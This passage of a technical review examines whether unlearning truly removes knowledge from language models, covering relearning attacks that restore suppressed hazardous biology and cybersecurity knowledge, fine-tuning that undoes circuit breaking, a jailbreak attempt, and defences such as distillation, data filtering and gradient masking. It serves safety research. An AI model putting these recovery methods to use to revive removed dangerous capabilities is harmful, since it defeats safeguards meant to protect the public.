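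Their experiment on WMDP is harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues retrained unlearned versions of Zephyr and Llama 3 on general paragraphs about biology and computer security. They based these paragraphs on public articles and checked them for direct answers to the test questions. Another language model then scored the retrained models' written answers. In one example the score fell from 8 to 1 after unlearning and returned to 8 after retraining. But the unlearned model's answer was garbled as well as uninformative. A model that can write sentences again will score higher even if it has recovered little specialised knowledge, and general paragraphs about viruses can supply plausible vocabulary. The experiment with invented book titles avoids both problems.

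### The form of the sentence

Hu and colleagues expected related content to jog a model's memory. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that the form of the retraining sentences matters more than their subject. They also used TOFU, which has 4,000 questions and answers about 200 authors, and made Llama 2 forget ten of the authors. The test questions asked for an author's full name, given details such as a place and date of birth. They compared two kinds of retraining text:

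- Other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. These questions and their answers contain the names that the model had to recover.
- Questions asking for the full names of different authors, such as one born in Taipei in 1991. These have the same form as the test questions but none of the forgotten names.

After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, the first kind restored none of the names, however long the retraining lasted, while the second kind restored them within a few steps. The pattern was similar for two other unlearning methods and for Phi-1.5.

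Yoon and colleagues also gave the same retraining to a control model that had learned about the other 190 authors but never about these ten. It produced none of the ten names at any point, with either kind of text. The score counted only exact full names, so guessing did not raise it. The names that returned in the unlearned model must therefore have survived in its weights.

Yoon and colleagues attribute the recovery to the wording of the answers the model had to unlearn. Most of these contain a stock phrase, such as "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the whole answer, and since the phrase recurs in many answers, much of the change suppresses the phrase. They found that the model's average loss on the words of the phrase, divided by its average loss on the name, rose steadily during unlearning. Retraining on other authors' names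 makes the phrase probable again, and the model then gives the forgotten names again too.

If this is right, varying the phrasing during unlearning should make the method act on the names themselves. Yoon and colleagues repeated the experiment with the questions rewritten in many forms. The ratio now settled near 1, and after 50 steps of unlearning, no names returned when they retrained the model. General performance also suffered less, because the model needed fewer steps to forget. The names may have been removed, or at least suppressed in a way that retraining on questions of the same form does not reverse.

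The explanation only partly fits Deeb and Roger's results. Their retraining questions had the same form as their test questions, which is consistent with it. But they had unlearned the facts from ordinary sentences, with several phrasings for each fact, so their methods cannot have relied on blocking one stock phrase.

### Text on unrelated subjects

Results conflict on whether training on unrelated text can bring back forgotten material. In an earlier benchmark that ranked retraining texts by topic, closer topics appeared to restore more. But the texts differed in length, so some models had received more training than others. When Yoon and colleagues re-examined the benchmark, giving every model the same number of steps and taking its best score, most of the ranking disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, twenty paragraphs of "Lorem ipsum", the meaningless Latin that designers use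 as filler, did about as well as text about Harry Potter himself.

A model cannot learn about Harry Potter from filler text. However, the score measured how closely the wording of its answers matched the original model's, so the score could rise partly because the model had returned to its old style of answering.

*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested models altered with methods related to RMU. Fine-tuning on a few examples from the forget set, or on related ones, fully restored the lost knowledge, but fine-tuning on irrelevant examples did not. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) also found that retraining on the forgotten examples restores far more knowledge than retraining on paraphrases or other substitutes. With every method it tested, the knowledge returned if retraining went on long enough. That result is weak evidence of suppression, because the retraining text included the forgotten examples,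 which any model would eventually learn.

Xu and colleagues compared three sources of retraining text directly. They used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, forget a collection of scientific abstracts and computer code in 100 successive requests. Accuracy on this material fell from 78.9% to zero. The table shows the accuracy after retraining, with the amount of text given as a percentage of the size of the forget set:

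| Amount of text | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Training on a tenth of the forget set restored most of the lost accuracy, though it could have directly taught the model only a tenth of the material. Training on text from the retain set eventually restored almost as much, but much less efficiently, and unrelated text restored even less.

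Xu and colleagues also tried to recover the knowledge without retraining. They rephrased the prompts, added a standard jailbreak (wording designed to get round a model's restrictions), put five forgotten examples in the prompt, and stored the weights at lower precision, which had revived forgotten material in earlier work. None of these raised accuracy above 0.03%. An unlearned model can therefore resist all four methods and still regain its performance after brief retraining.

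### Repairing a damaged model

However, Xu and colleagues' score of zero means that the model had lost much more than the forget set. A model that has never seen a particular abstract can still predict many of its words, using what it learned from English text and other abstracts. Even with slightly gentler settings, the same method cut accuracy on the retain set from 65.5% to 6.2%, and a score in school mathematics from 39.6% to zero. When training on unrelated text brings such a model back to 65.7% on the forgotten abstracts, much of the gain may come from recovering its general ability with language and code.

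*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes retraining a copy of Zephyr that gradient ascent had badly damaged. Retraining raised the model's score on the forgotten material by 16.5 percentage points, but it also raised its score on general knowledge from 26.3% to 54.5%. The retraining had partly repaired the model, so the gain on the forgotten material did not show that the targeted knowledge had survived.

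Deeb and Roger's test is much less vulnerable to this problem, because general repair can make a model better at answering multiple-choice questions but cannot supply the information needed to pick the correct year from four options.

The main experiments by Xu and colleagues raise a different difficulty. They retrained the models on the whole forget set, which could have taught the material anew. Several models ended up with higher accuracy than before unlearning, which is some sign that it did. In one case, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 77.6% after unlearning, then rose to 83.8% after retraining. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may sharpen features tied to the forgotten text, so the model gains more from seeing it again. A simpler explanation is that the model had just trained on that text.

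In other runs, even retraining on the forget set failed to restore what was lost. When Xu and colleagues applied 100 unlearning requests with larger changes to the weights at each step, gradient ascent again drove accuracy on the forget set to zero, and retraining raised it only to 2.1%. Accuracy on the retain set also fell to zero and recovered only to 1.8%. They call this forgetting irreversible, but a model that had never seen the material would presumably learn a good deal from the same text. The failure therefore suggests that the procedure erased nearly everything the model knew and also ruined its ability to learn.

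Developers would prefer unlearning to be irreversible and to leave the rest of the model intact. Xu and colleagues found one apparent case, using a method that changes only the weights with the most influence on the forgotten material. In one run, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. Accuracy on the retain set also fell, from 65.5% to 51.4%. They got similar results with two 8-billion-parameter models.

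They call these cases only "seemingly" irreversible, and the caution is justified, because they retrained these models only on unrelated text or on half of the retain set. In their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance, but they did not try this on the apparent exceptions. Deeb and Roger's method would be a stricter test of these cases, because it trains the model on most of the forgotten facts and tests it on the rest.

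### Changes inside the network

Measurements of a model's activations or weights might show, without any retraining, whether knowledge has survived. Xu and colleagues used several such measurements. For their summary measure, they took the two directions in which the original model's activations vary most at each layer, calculated how far the activations' average position along these directions moves after unlearning, and averaged this distance over all layers.

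Yi-6B recovered in the runs where unlearning had moved its activations less. In these runs, gradient ascent moved the activations by about 10 to 12 units on average, and retraining brought them back to within 1 to 2 units of their original position. In the irreversible runs, the activations moved by about 133 units and were still about 105 units away after retraining. Accuracy after unlearning was very low in both cases, so it could not have been used to predict which runs were reversible.

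Two other measures gave consistent results. One compares which inputs the original and altered models treat as similar, and the other estimates how much each weight affects the predictions. Both changed only mildly or temporarily when forgetting was reversible. Xu and colleagues conclude that models often retain knowledge when their answers suggest it is gone.

However, the distance that unlearning moves a model's activations does not reliably predict recovery across methods. In an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, one run of gradient ascent moved the activations by 2.6 units, and retraining restored accuracy from zero to 77.2%. A run with a different unlearning method moved them by only 1.3 units but was harder to reverse, with retraining raising accuracy from 20.6% to 43.6%. The distance may predict recovery for one method on one model, but a tester would need to calibrate it for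 each combination.

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for the mechanism of suppression. They estimated how much each neuron, meaning a single number among the activations, raises or lowers the probability of the answer that the model should forget, by multiplying the neuron's activation by the rate at which the probability changes with it. If unlearning erases a fact, the neurons that favour the answer should lose influence. In most of the methods they tested, those neurons kept most of their influence, and the larger change was that other neurons began to lower the answer's probability.

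They then retrained models of about 3 billion weights on a tenth of a forget set about celebrities and tested them on the rest. The questions had three options, and the test used only those that the unlearned model had answered wrongly, so every model started from 0%. If retraining only made a model's answers random, about a third would be right. With a version of Llama 3.2, models unlearned with four of the six existing methods clearly exceeded that level after retraining, and the one unlearned with gradient ascent reached 68%.

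Most of the results for unrelated retraining do not pass this check. Yang and colleagues retrained the same models on 1,000 examples of general instructions and report that forgotten knowledge returned after most unlearning methods. But Llama 3.2 scored between 14% and 33%, no more than scrambled answers would produce. One result for Qwen 2.5 is more convincing, with a score of 64% after unlearning by gradient ascent and then retraining.

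Their own method discourages neurons from suppressing the answer, and after retraining on a tenth of the forget set, Llama 3.2 scored only 15%. That score alone could mean that the model kept giving the same wrong answers. Measurements in the middle layers are better evidence that the facts were removed. A model with no information about the answer would rate the right answer there as more probable than a randomly chosen wrong one 50% of the time. After the new method, the figure was close to 50%. After gradient difference, it was only about 20%. Such a consistent preference for wrong answers makes it possible to infer the right one, so by the mutual-information standard the model still holds the fact.

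### Code models

A code model may keep recommending functions that a software library has retired. In 2026, *Suppression is not Deletion* tested four ways of making code models unlearn such functions. The models had about 7 billion weights, stored at reduced precision. A small amount of further fine-tuning brought the outdated functions back in two families of models and for two libraries.

If the fine-tuning examples included the functions under test, some of this rebound may be new learning. The study also used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, to tell outdated from current usage. The probes worked as well after unlearning as before. This evidence does not depend on retraining the model, but the two kinds of usage may differ in their surface text, and a probe could detect that difference even if the model no longer encoded which one was outdated.

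### Larger models

These experiments used models with roughly 1 billion to 14 billion weights. Deeb and Roger's main results come from a model with 8 billion weights, and Yoon and colleagues' from one with 7 billion. The leading commercial models are almost certainly much larger.

Model size makes no obvious difference to whether unlearned facts can return, within the range that researchers have tested. Xu and colleagues found recovery in models with 3, 6, 7, 8 and 14 billion weights. In the 14-billion-weight model, gradient ascent cut accuracy on the forget set to 48.4%, and retraining on that set raised it to 77.0%. They note that nobody has yet confirmed their findings on much larger models.

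The basic result will probably carry over to larger models, since unlearning methods reward blocking an answer as much as erasing it at any model size. How much retraining on some facts restores others is harder to predict. A larger network has more room to store and block facts separately, so retraining on some might restore fewer of the others, even if all of them were still there.

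## Comparison with models that never learned the material

If a model regains lost performance after a little training, it may have kept what it once learned, or the material may be easy to learn. In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi trained language models on educational web text after removing the fifth with the most medical content. Their largest model had about a billion weights and trained on roughly 20 billion tokens. It then needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical research articles to predict such articles as well as a model trained on the unfiltered text. If an unlearning method had produced this model, its quick relearning would have looked like proof that the method had only suppressed the medical knowledge.

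Even when a model returns completely to normal performance, it may have learned the material anew. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes protein language models trained without any viral proteins or their relatives. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins brought these models almost to the level of models trained on unfiltered data.

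In other cases, a comparison confirms that the original learning survived. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted*, made image classifiers unlearn an unusual tenth of their airplane pictures. Accuracy on these pictures fell to about 50%. Fine-tuning on the other pictures alone then raised it to nearly 100% for many unlearning methods. A network trained from scratch without the unusual pictures stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning, so the improvement came from the original learning. There was no such contrast when the unlearned pictures were typical, presumably because any network that has seen other airplanes can recognise them.

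### Two students with the same behaviour

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, asked whether a model that behaves exactly as if it had never learned something has really lost it. They trained a model with 100 million weights on 2 billion tokens, half English and half Korean, and a second model of the same design, the *oracle*, on the English half only. The oracle behaves as a perfectly unlearned model should.

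They then trained two more models, the students, to copy the oracle. At each point in a text, the oracle assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the student adjusts its weights to give the same probabilities. The quantity to minimise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ p(w) · log(p(w) / q(w)),

where p(w) is the oracle's probability for the token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero only if the two models agree completely. The students practised on both English and Korean text, so they learned to be as bad at Korean as the oracle was.

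One student started as a copy of the bilingual model and the other from random weights. In both cases the divergence fell almost to zero. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the oracle and both students on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step, and compared the fastest relearning from each model. The student that started as the bilingual model relearned Korean quickly. The student that started from random weights was much slower, at about the same pace as the oracle. The order was the same at every learning rate.

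The student with random starting weights controls for the possibility that copying the oracle itself makes a model quick to learn Korean. If that were the cause, both students would have learned it quickly. They differed only in their starting weights, so the faster one must have kept something from its bilingual training.

Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with arithmetic. The original model learned all four operations from equations and word problems, mixed with English text. The oracle's training data had additional English text in place of multiplication and division. As before, both students matched the oracle, and the one that had started from the original model regained multiplication and division much faster.

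Models that behave identically can therefore retain different structure. Ren and colleagues' definition of ideal unlearning does not account for this, because it concerns only a model's outputs. The first student came very close to meeting that definition and still had most of a head start in Korean.

A model can also match on some prompts but not on others. In experiments with invented facts, *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* selected unlearned models that matched a retrained one on the phrasings used in training. On new phrasings, their loss on the forgotten facts was 2.82 units lower than that of a model that had never learned them, which corresponds to probabilities about 17 times as high. Lee and colleagues matched their students on a broad sample of Korean, which makes such a gap less likely, but the two students might still have responded differently to other kinds of prompts.

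The baseline also varies. When the same study repeated the retraining, the loss on individual facts often shifted. For nine facts in ten, the shift was at most 0.93 units, or a factor of about 2.5 in probability. A small difference between an altered model and a single baseline may therefore be due to chance.

### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh network

Developers of a commercial model don't have a version that never learned the material, so Lee and colleagues tried a substitute. They first applied an ordinary unlearning method, then trained a randomly initialized network to copy the resulting model's outputs, a process called *distillation*. They tested gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains the model to assign equal probability to every possible next token on the material to be forgotten.

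The students relearned the lost material much more slowly than the unlearned models they were distilled from. In some cases they were nearly as slow as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

A likely reason is that the student never has access to the original weights and can learn about the forgotten material only from its teacher's outputs. The result then depends on how well the teacher has unlearned. On arithmetic, a model unlearned with RMU got 62% of addition and subtraction right and 6.8% of multiplication and division. One unlearned with MaxEnt got 80% and 1.3%, and distillation worked better with MaxEnt. A teacher might also pass on a fact indirectly. Yang and colleagues found that gradient difference made a model consistently rate the right answer below wrong ones, and a student could learn that pattern.

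Distillation requires far less labelling than filtering, because filtering involves checking the whole training text for unwanted material. Lee and colleagues labelled less than 0.01% of their training text, but they had to train a new model.

### Damaging the network and repairing it

To reduce this cost, Lee and colleagues developed a method they call UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). It begins with an unlearned model, damages all its weights, and then repairs it by distillation from the undamaged copy. The damaged weights are

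θ(damaged) = (1 − α) · θ(unlearned) + α · β · N,

where N is a set of random weights like those of an untrained network. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weights to give up, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, for example, each weight becomes 40% of its old value plus 6% of a random one. If both numbers are 1, nothing of the old model remains. Distillation continues until the student regains 95% of its teacher's performance on the retained material, or has gone through the training text once.

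More damage made the models harder to retrain, but it also took longer to repair. For Korean, resistance to retraining grew roughly in line with the extra computing, and even α = 0.2 made a noticeable difference. Arithmetic needed an α of about 0.55 or more. At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% as much computing.

The amount of noise mattered little, and shrinking the weights could also work. As in Stone and Jupp's networks, shrinking removes nothing by itself, since rescaling the weights would undo it. If shrinking followed by repair does remove the knowledge, the removal must happen during the repair, when distillation changes weights that shrinking has made easier to overwrite.

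UNDO gave weaker results on a more realistic task. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion weights, to remove the hazardous knowledge covered by WMDP. It made relearning harder in both biology and cybersecurity, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off between resistance to relearning and general performance. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. No version of Gemma 2 was trained without the hazardous material, so nobody can say how close UNDO came to removing the knowledge.

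Even with a saving of 20–40%, retraining a leading model would be very expensive. However, developers often distil their large models anyway, to get smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and unlearning the large model first would add little to the cost of distillation.

### Leaving the material out

If the material is filtered out of the training data, it doesn't have to be removed from the model later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. To keep out knowledge related to biological weapons, they flagged every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist. Their strictest version dropped all flagged documents, between 8% and 9% of the total. A second version used a classifier to readmit some of them in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing, and the models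 did as well on unrelated tests as one trained on unfiltered data.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing material by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of biology papers. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as much as models with the best existing safeguards added after training.

In another test, which bears more directly on suppression, they fine-tuned the models on general Wikipedia articles. This had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology, but it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations when it reads harmful text. Since the articles did not teach the filtered models the biology, the circuit-broken models must have recovered what they had learned earlier. Most experiments on retraining with unrelated text lack this control.

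The filtered models lacked facts about dangerous biology, but they could still answer questions about it when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

Most filters miss some of what they are meant to remove. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford compared removing whole medical documents with removing individual medical words and phrases (token filtering). The document filter left a good deal of medicine in the text. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, an unfiltered model would need about a thirtieth of the document-filtered model's computing to match it on medical text, but less than a seven-thousandth of the token-filtered model's computing to match that one.

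A "never-trained" baseline may have learned some of the material, which can make an unlearning method look better than it is. A baseline that already knows some medicine will learn the rest quickly, so the altered model's head start will look smaller.

### Confining knowledge to chosen weights

Developers can also plan for removal while they train a model. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a small part of a network for biology and deleted that part after training. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units.

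Their method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), treats three kinds of text differently:

- When the model reads an article labelled as biology, only the reserved weights can change.
- For a small sample of other articles, the reserved weights are set to zero, so the model learns to manage without them.
- On the remaining text, training proceeds as usual and can change any weight.

After training, Shilov and colleagues permanently set the reserved weights to zero. They then fine-tuned the model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything. They fine-tuned three other models in the same way: one unlearned with RMU, one trained without biology articles, and one trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or earth science. The table gives the amount of biology text each model needed. The last column gives the savings, calculated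 with the model trained without biology articles alone as the baseline.

| Model | Biology tokens needed | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | 0.85 |
| Biology filtered out | 85 million | 0 |
| Biology and related subjects filtered out | 92 million | −0.08 |
| Gradient masking | 92 million | −0.08 |

The model trained with the biology-only filter is the fairer baseline, because the SGTM model's training data also included medicine and chemistry. Measured against that baseline, RMU preserved most of the head start in relearning, while gradient masking removed all of it. The SGTM model may have relearned slowly partly because it was slightly weaker overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models of equal general ability, the difference disappeared in the later stages of fine-tuning.

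The method tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. After the deletion, the model's Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, although its training data had included 144 million unlabelled ones. Once the reserved weights specialise in Spanish, they seem to store most of what the model learns from unlabelled Spanish too.

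This approach requires about 5–6% more computing for the same general performance, and developers have to decide in advance what they may want to remove. The models were also very small. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since used the same general approach with models of up to 32 billion weights, but it confined new learning to small modules added to an already trained model. It therefore does not show that the approach works for knowledge from pretraining at that size.

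### Slower than a model that never learned

Relearning can also take longer than learning from scratch. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of the training text, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one gradient ascent step on some of those documents to make the medical text less probable. Their largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to reach the unfiltered model's level on medical articles. With filtering alone, it needed 0.10 million, so the savings are about −19.

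This is useful against misuse but is not evidence of more complete removal. The filtered model never trained on those documents, whereas the other model trained on them in reverse, so the second model's weights may contain more information about them. The advantage also shrank with longer fine-tuning, and by the end the model trained in reverse performed about as well on medical questions as a model with token filtering alone.

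Removal also does not guarantee slow relearning. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs a case in which a model that never saw a dataset can reach the target performance in one fine-tuning step. Learning speed depends on other factors besides prior knowledge of the material, such as the order of earlier training. After removal, a model should therefore relearn at about the same speed as a suitable baseline, whether fast or slow.

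### Whether removal after training can be cheap

Bruce Lee, the first author of the distillation paper, suspects that robust removal after training requires a lot of compute. Training finds weights that are useful for prediction, and the same weights support many capacities, so removing one capacity would mean rebuilding much of what the others depend on. The more structure has to change, the more compute this would take. On this view, unlearning methods keep failing because robust removal with little compute is an unrealistic goal, and a better algorithm would not help.

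This is a conjecture, but some evidence supports it. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) used gradient masking for different fractions of training to produce models whose knowledge of biology was entangled with other knowledge to different degrees. The more entangled it was, the more unlearning damaged other knowledge. Siddiqui and colleagues found that they could predict an image classifier's resistance to relearning from how far unlearning had moved its weights. That fits Lee's view that lasting removal requires extensive damage.

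Several methods designed to resist relearning have also failed in later tests. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights that can change slightly with little effect on the outputs, and RepNoise adds noise to the model's representations of harmful material. Both weakened considerably when Lee and colleagues extended retraining from 40 steps to 500. TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, added no resistance when Siddiqui and colleagues tested it on image classifiers. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) introduced a new method but reported that neither it nor any of the older methods tested withstood 200 steps of fine-tuning.

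The best evidence against Lee's view comes from *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. It examined how unlearning changes a model's activations and found that most of the change lies along a few directions in which the activations already vary a great deal. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change along these directions, but much less along the others. A simplified mathematical model explains the difference:

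Share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ² · T),

where σ² is the variance of the activations along a direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If one direction has a hundred times the variance of another, retraining reverses the same share of the change in a hundredth of the steps.

The proposed remedy, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), ignores the high-variance directions when calculating what to change. The study tested it on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with Deeb and Roger's method. The table shows accuracy on the held-out facts before and after retraining on the others. CIR is an earlier method that removes the dominant directions from each weight update. Both CIR versions tested here also push the outputs of the feed-forward layers away from their original values.

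| Facts | Original model | RMU | CIR | CIR with MCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% → 54.6% | 20.2% → 37.2% | 25.9% → 31.6% |
| Biology | 64.0% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 22.8% → 26.4% |
| Years of events | 68.4% | 33.0% → 64.3% | 32.7% → 39.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

Guessing would give about 25%, so the last column shows little recovery. General knowledge also hardly suffered, since MMLU scores stayed within 1.3 points of the original 65.1%. The targeted facts came from pretraining, and earlier methods had failed to remove them. The procedure also took far less compute than retraining.

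But Deeb and Roger's test can miss facts that unlearning has hidden separately from one another, and MCU may hide them this way. MCU is designed to shift its changes towards directions that, according to the study, hold information specific to individual examples, so retraining on other facts might not restore the hidden ones even if they were still in the weights. A stronger test would retrain the model on the held-out facts themselves and check whether it picks them up faster than a model that had never learned them.

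Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, included a baseline model that had never learned the material. Their method adjusts each weight matrix as a whole instead of treating its numbers separately. They made a Llama model forget a tenth of the invented authors in TOFU, then retrained it on a tenth of the forgotten items, about 40 questions. They measured how much of the beginning of an answer the model needed to see before it could complete the rest. One version of the method stayed close to the baseline throughout retraining. It combined the whole-matrix updates with negative preference optimisation (NPO), a more stable relative of gradient ascent. This looks like removal, but the model had learned about the invented authors through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's results suggest that facts learned this way are easier to remove than those learned in pretraining.

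*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) introduced BECON, a method intended to make the fine-tuning itself less effective. After NPO, retraining on 60 examples from the forget set brought Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions back to 63%, close to the 64% that Choi and colleagues measured in the unaltered model. After BECON, accuracy following the same retraining was 36%.

That is a large improvement, but 60 examples is far less retraining than the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used on their filtered models. BECON may also have removed nothing and only made the model harder to fine-tune. For knowledge acquired in pretraining, distillation and gradient masking have matched a never-trained baseline under prolonged retraining in small models, but none of these newer methods has yet done so. Lee may still be wrong, but showing that would require a result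 of this kind.

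## Recovery after physical damage to networks and brains

A network that has lost many of its connections can quickly regain its old performance when retrained, even on items left out of the retraining. Recovery therefore does not show that nothing was destroyed. Deleting connections tests this more directly than unlearning does, because the deleted weights are gone. Unlearning methods shift the weights, so researchers have to infer from retraining how much they still contain.

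### Deleting connections from a reading network

In *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, Plaut (1992) used a small network that Hinton and Shallice had built to imitate reading problems caused by brain damage. It read 40 words of three or four letters. One group of units encoded a word's spelling, and 68 others encoded its meaning as a list of features. A direct pathway ran from the spelling units through a layer of intermediate units to the meaning units, producing a rough version of the meaning. A second pathway ran from the meaning units to a set of "clean-up" units and back, refining the rough version until it matched the right word.

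After training the network to read all 40 words, Plaut deleted half of the connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units, which reduced accuracy to about 20%. He divided the words into two sets of 20, equally difficult for the damaged network, and retrained it on one set only. Accuracy on that set rose above 90% within 20 passes. Accuracy on the other 20 words, which the network had not seen since the damage, rose from 20% to 68%. When he retrained the network on all 40 words, it recovered completely within 50 passes. These figures are averages over 20 random deletions, with each set used in turn for retraining.

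Recovery was much poorer after damage near the input. Deleting 30% of the connections from the spelling units to the intermediate units also cut accuracy to about 20%, but the practised words needed more than 40 passes to get above 90%, and the unpractised words did not improve at all. Damage to the next set of connections, from the intermediate units to the meaning units, gave results in between. The unpractised words gained 24% as much as the practised ones, compared with 61% after damage to the clean-up pathway.

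Plaut's explanation is that the damaged connections carried out different kinds of mapping. Retraining on one word changes the weights to suit that word, which also helps other words that need similar changes. Words with similar meanings need similar clean-up, so practice on some of them helps with the rest. The mapping from the spelling units lacks this regularity. "Cat" looks like "cot" but is closer in meaning to "dog", so retraining these connections on one word does little to help with another.

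Much of the gain on unpractised words, which Plaut calls generalisation, must be recovery, in that it depended on the original learning. He did not test a network that had never learned the words, but it could hardly have produced the right meanings for the unpractised ones, since spelling gives no clue to meaning. The damaged network still had its whole direct pathway, which held information about every word, and half of the clean-up connections. Retraining could rebuild a fairly general clean-up skill around that information.

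So the deletion destroyed something that practice on other words could replace. Damage near the input instead destroyed information about particular words, which practice on other words could not restore. Fast recovery of unpractised items is therefore good evidence that information about those items survived, but it does not show that the rest of the machinery survived. Deeb and Roger's test on historical years is still informative, because its only purpose is to check whether the information survived.

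Recovery also depends on which items are practised. In a second simulation, Plaut invented 100 words, half with meanings close to a common prototype and half with more unusual meanings. After damage, practice on the unusual words helped the unpractised words more than practice on the typical words did. Practice on typical words even worsened performance on the unpractised unusual words. Plaut compares the words to points scattered around a centre, where the average of the outlying points is close to the centre but the average of the central points is far from the outliers. A relearning test could therefore miss surviving knowledge if all its practice items were typical.

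### How practice on one item restores another

Retraining on some items can restore others even when the items have nothing in common. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) trained a network on 100 random pairs of patterns, each pattern a string of ten zeros and ones. They then trained it on five new pairs, which interfered with its memory of the old ones, and retrained it on some of the original 100. Early in retraining, the pairs they left out improved almost as much as the pairs they included, even when they included only ten.

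The associations share weights, as in Stone and Jupp's networks, so practice on any of the old pairs pushes those weights back towards their old values. Hinton and Plaut compare the effect to correcting photographs from an out-of-focus camera. Someone with a sharp and a blurred photograph of the same scene can work out how the camera blurs things and apply the same correction to every other picture it takes.

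Hinton and Plaut (1987) wanted to bring back old memories temporarily, so they gave each connection in a network two weights, a slow one for long-term knowledge and a fast one that decays towards zero. Retraining let the fast weights cancel the interference from newer learning, and the newer learning returned as those weights decayed.

### A worked example with two weights

The size of the effect is easy to calculate for the kind of network that Stone and Jupp analysed, with two weights and one output. The network multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Suppose it has learned the correct outputs for two input patterns,

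a = (1, 0) and b = (1/2, √3/2).

Drawn as arrows, both patterns have length 1, and the angle between them is 60 degrees. Random damage now adds an error v₁ to the first weight and v₂ to the second. The errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a mean square of 1, and no direction of damage is more likely than another. The output for b is then wrong by

v₁/2 + (√3/2)v₂,

and its mean squared error is 1/4 + 3/4 = 1.

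Next, the network relearns a. Training moves the weights to the nearest point where the output for a is correct. Since a uses only the first weight, this removes v₁ and leaves v₂ unchanged. The output for b is now wrong by (√3/2)v₂, so relearning a has reduced the mean squared error on b by 25%, to 3/4.

For any angle θ between the two patterns, the general result is

Error on b after relearning a = (1 − cos²θ) × error on b before.

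The reduction is 75% at 30 degrees and 50% at 45 degrees. There is no reduction at 90 degrees, because the two patterns then share no component.

These are averages, and a particular case can go the other way. If both weights are too high by 1, relearning a cuts the squared error on b from 1.87 to 0.75. But if the first is too high by 1 and the second too low by 1, the two mistakes nearly cancel on b, so relearning a raises the squared error on b from 0.13 to 0.75.

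Comparison with a network that was never trained shows that the average gain is recovery. Suppose a new network starts with both weights at zero and has to produce unrelated outputs for a and b, each with a mean of zero and a mean square of 1. Its mean squared error on b is initially 1. Learning a makes it respond to b with half the output it learned for a. That response is unrelated to the correct output for b, so the error rises by 25%, to 1.25. The same practice reduces the damaged network's error by 25%.

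The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The network is linear, and it had learned both associations perfectly.
- The damage is random, has no preferred direction and does not depend on the patterns.
- Relearning continues until a is correct and takes the shortest route there, as ordinary training does in a linear network.

Hinton and Plaut reached a similar figure by a different method. For random patterns of zeros and ones in a network with no hidden layer, they calculated that a first small step of practice on one association improves another 25% as much as practising that one directly would. These contributions add up, so if the network practises 50 of its 100 associations, the other 50 initially improve 94% as much as the practised ones. The transfer shrinks as retraining proceeds.

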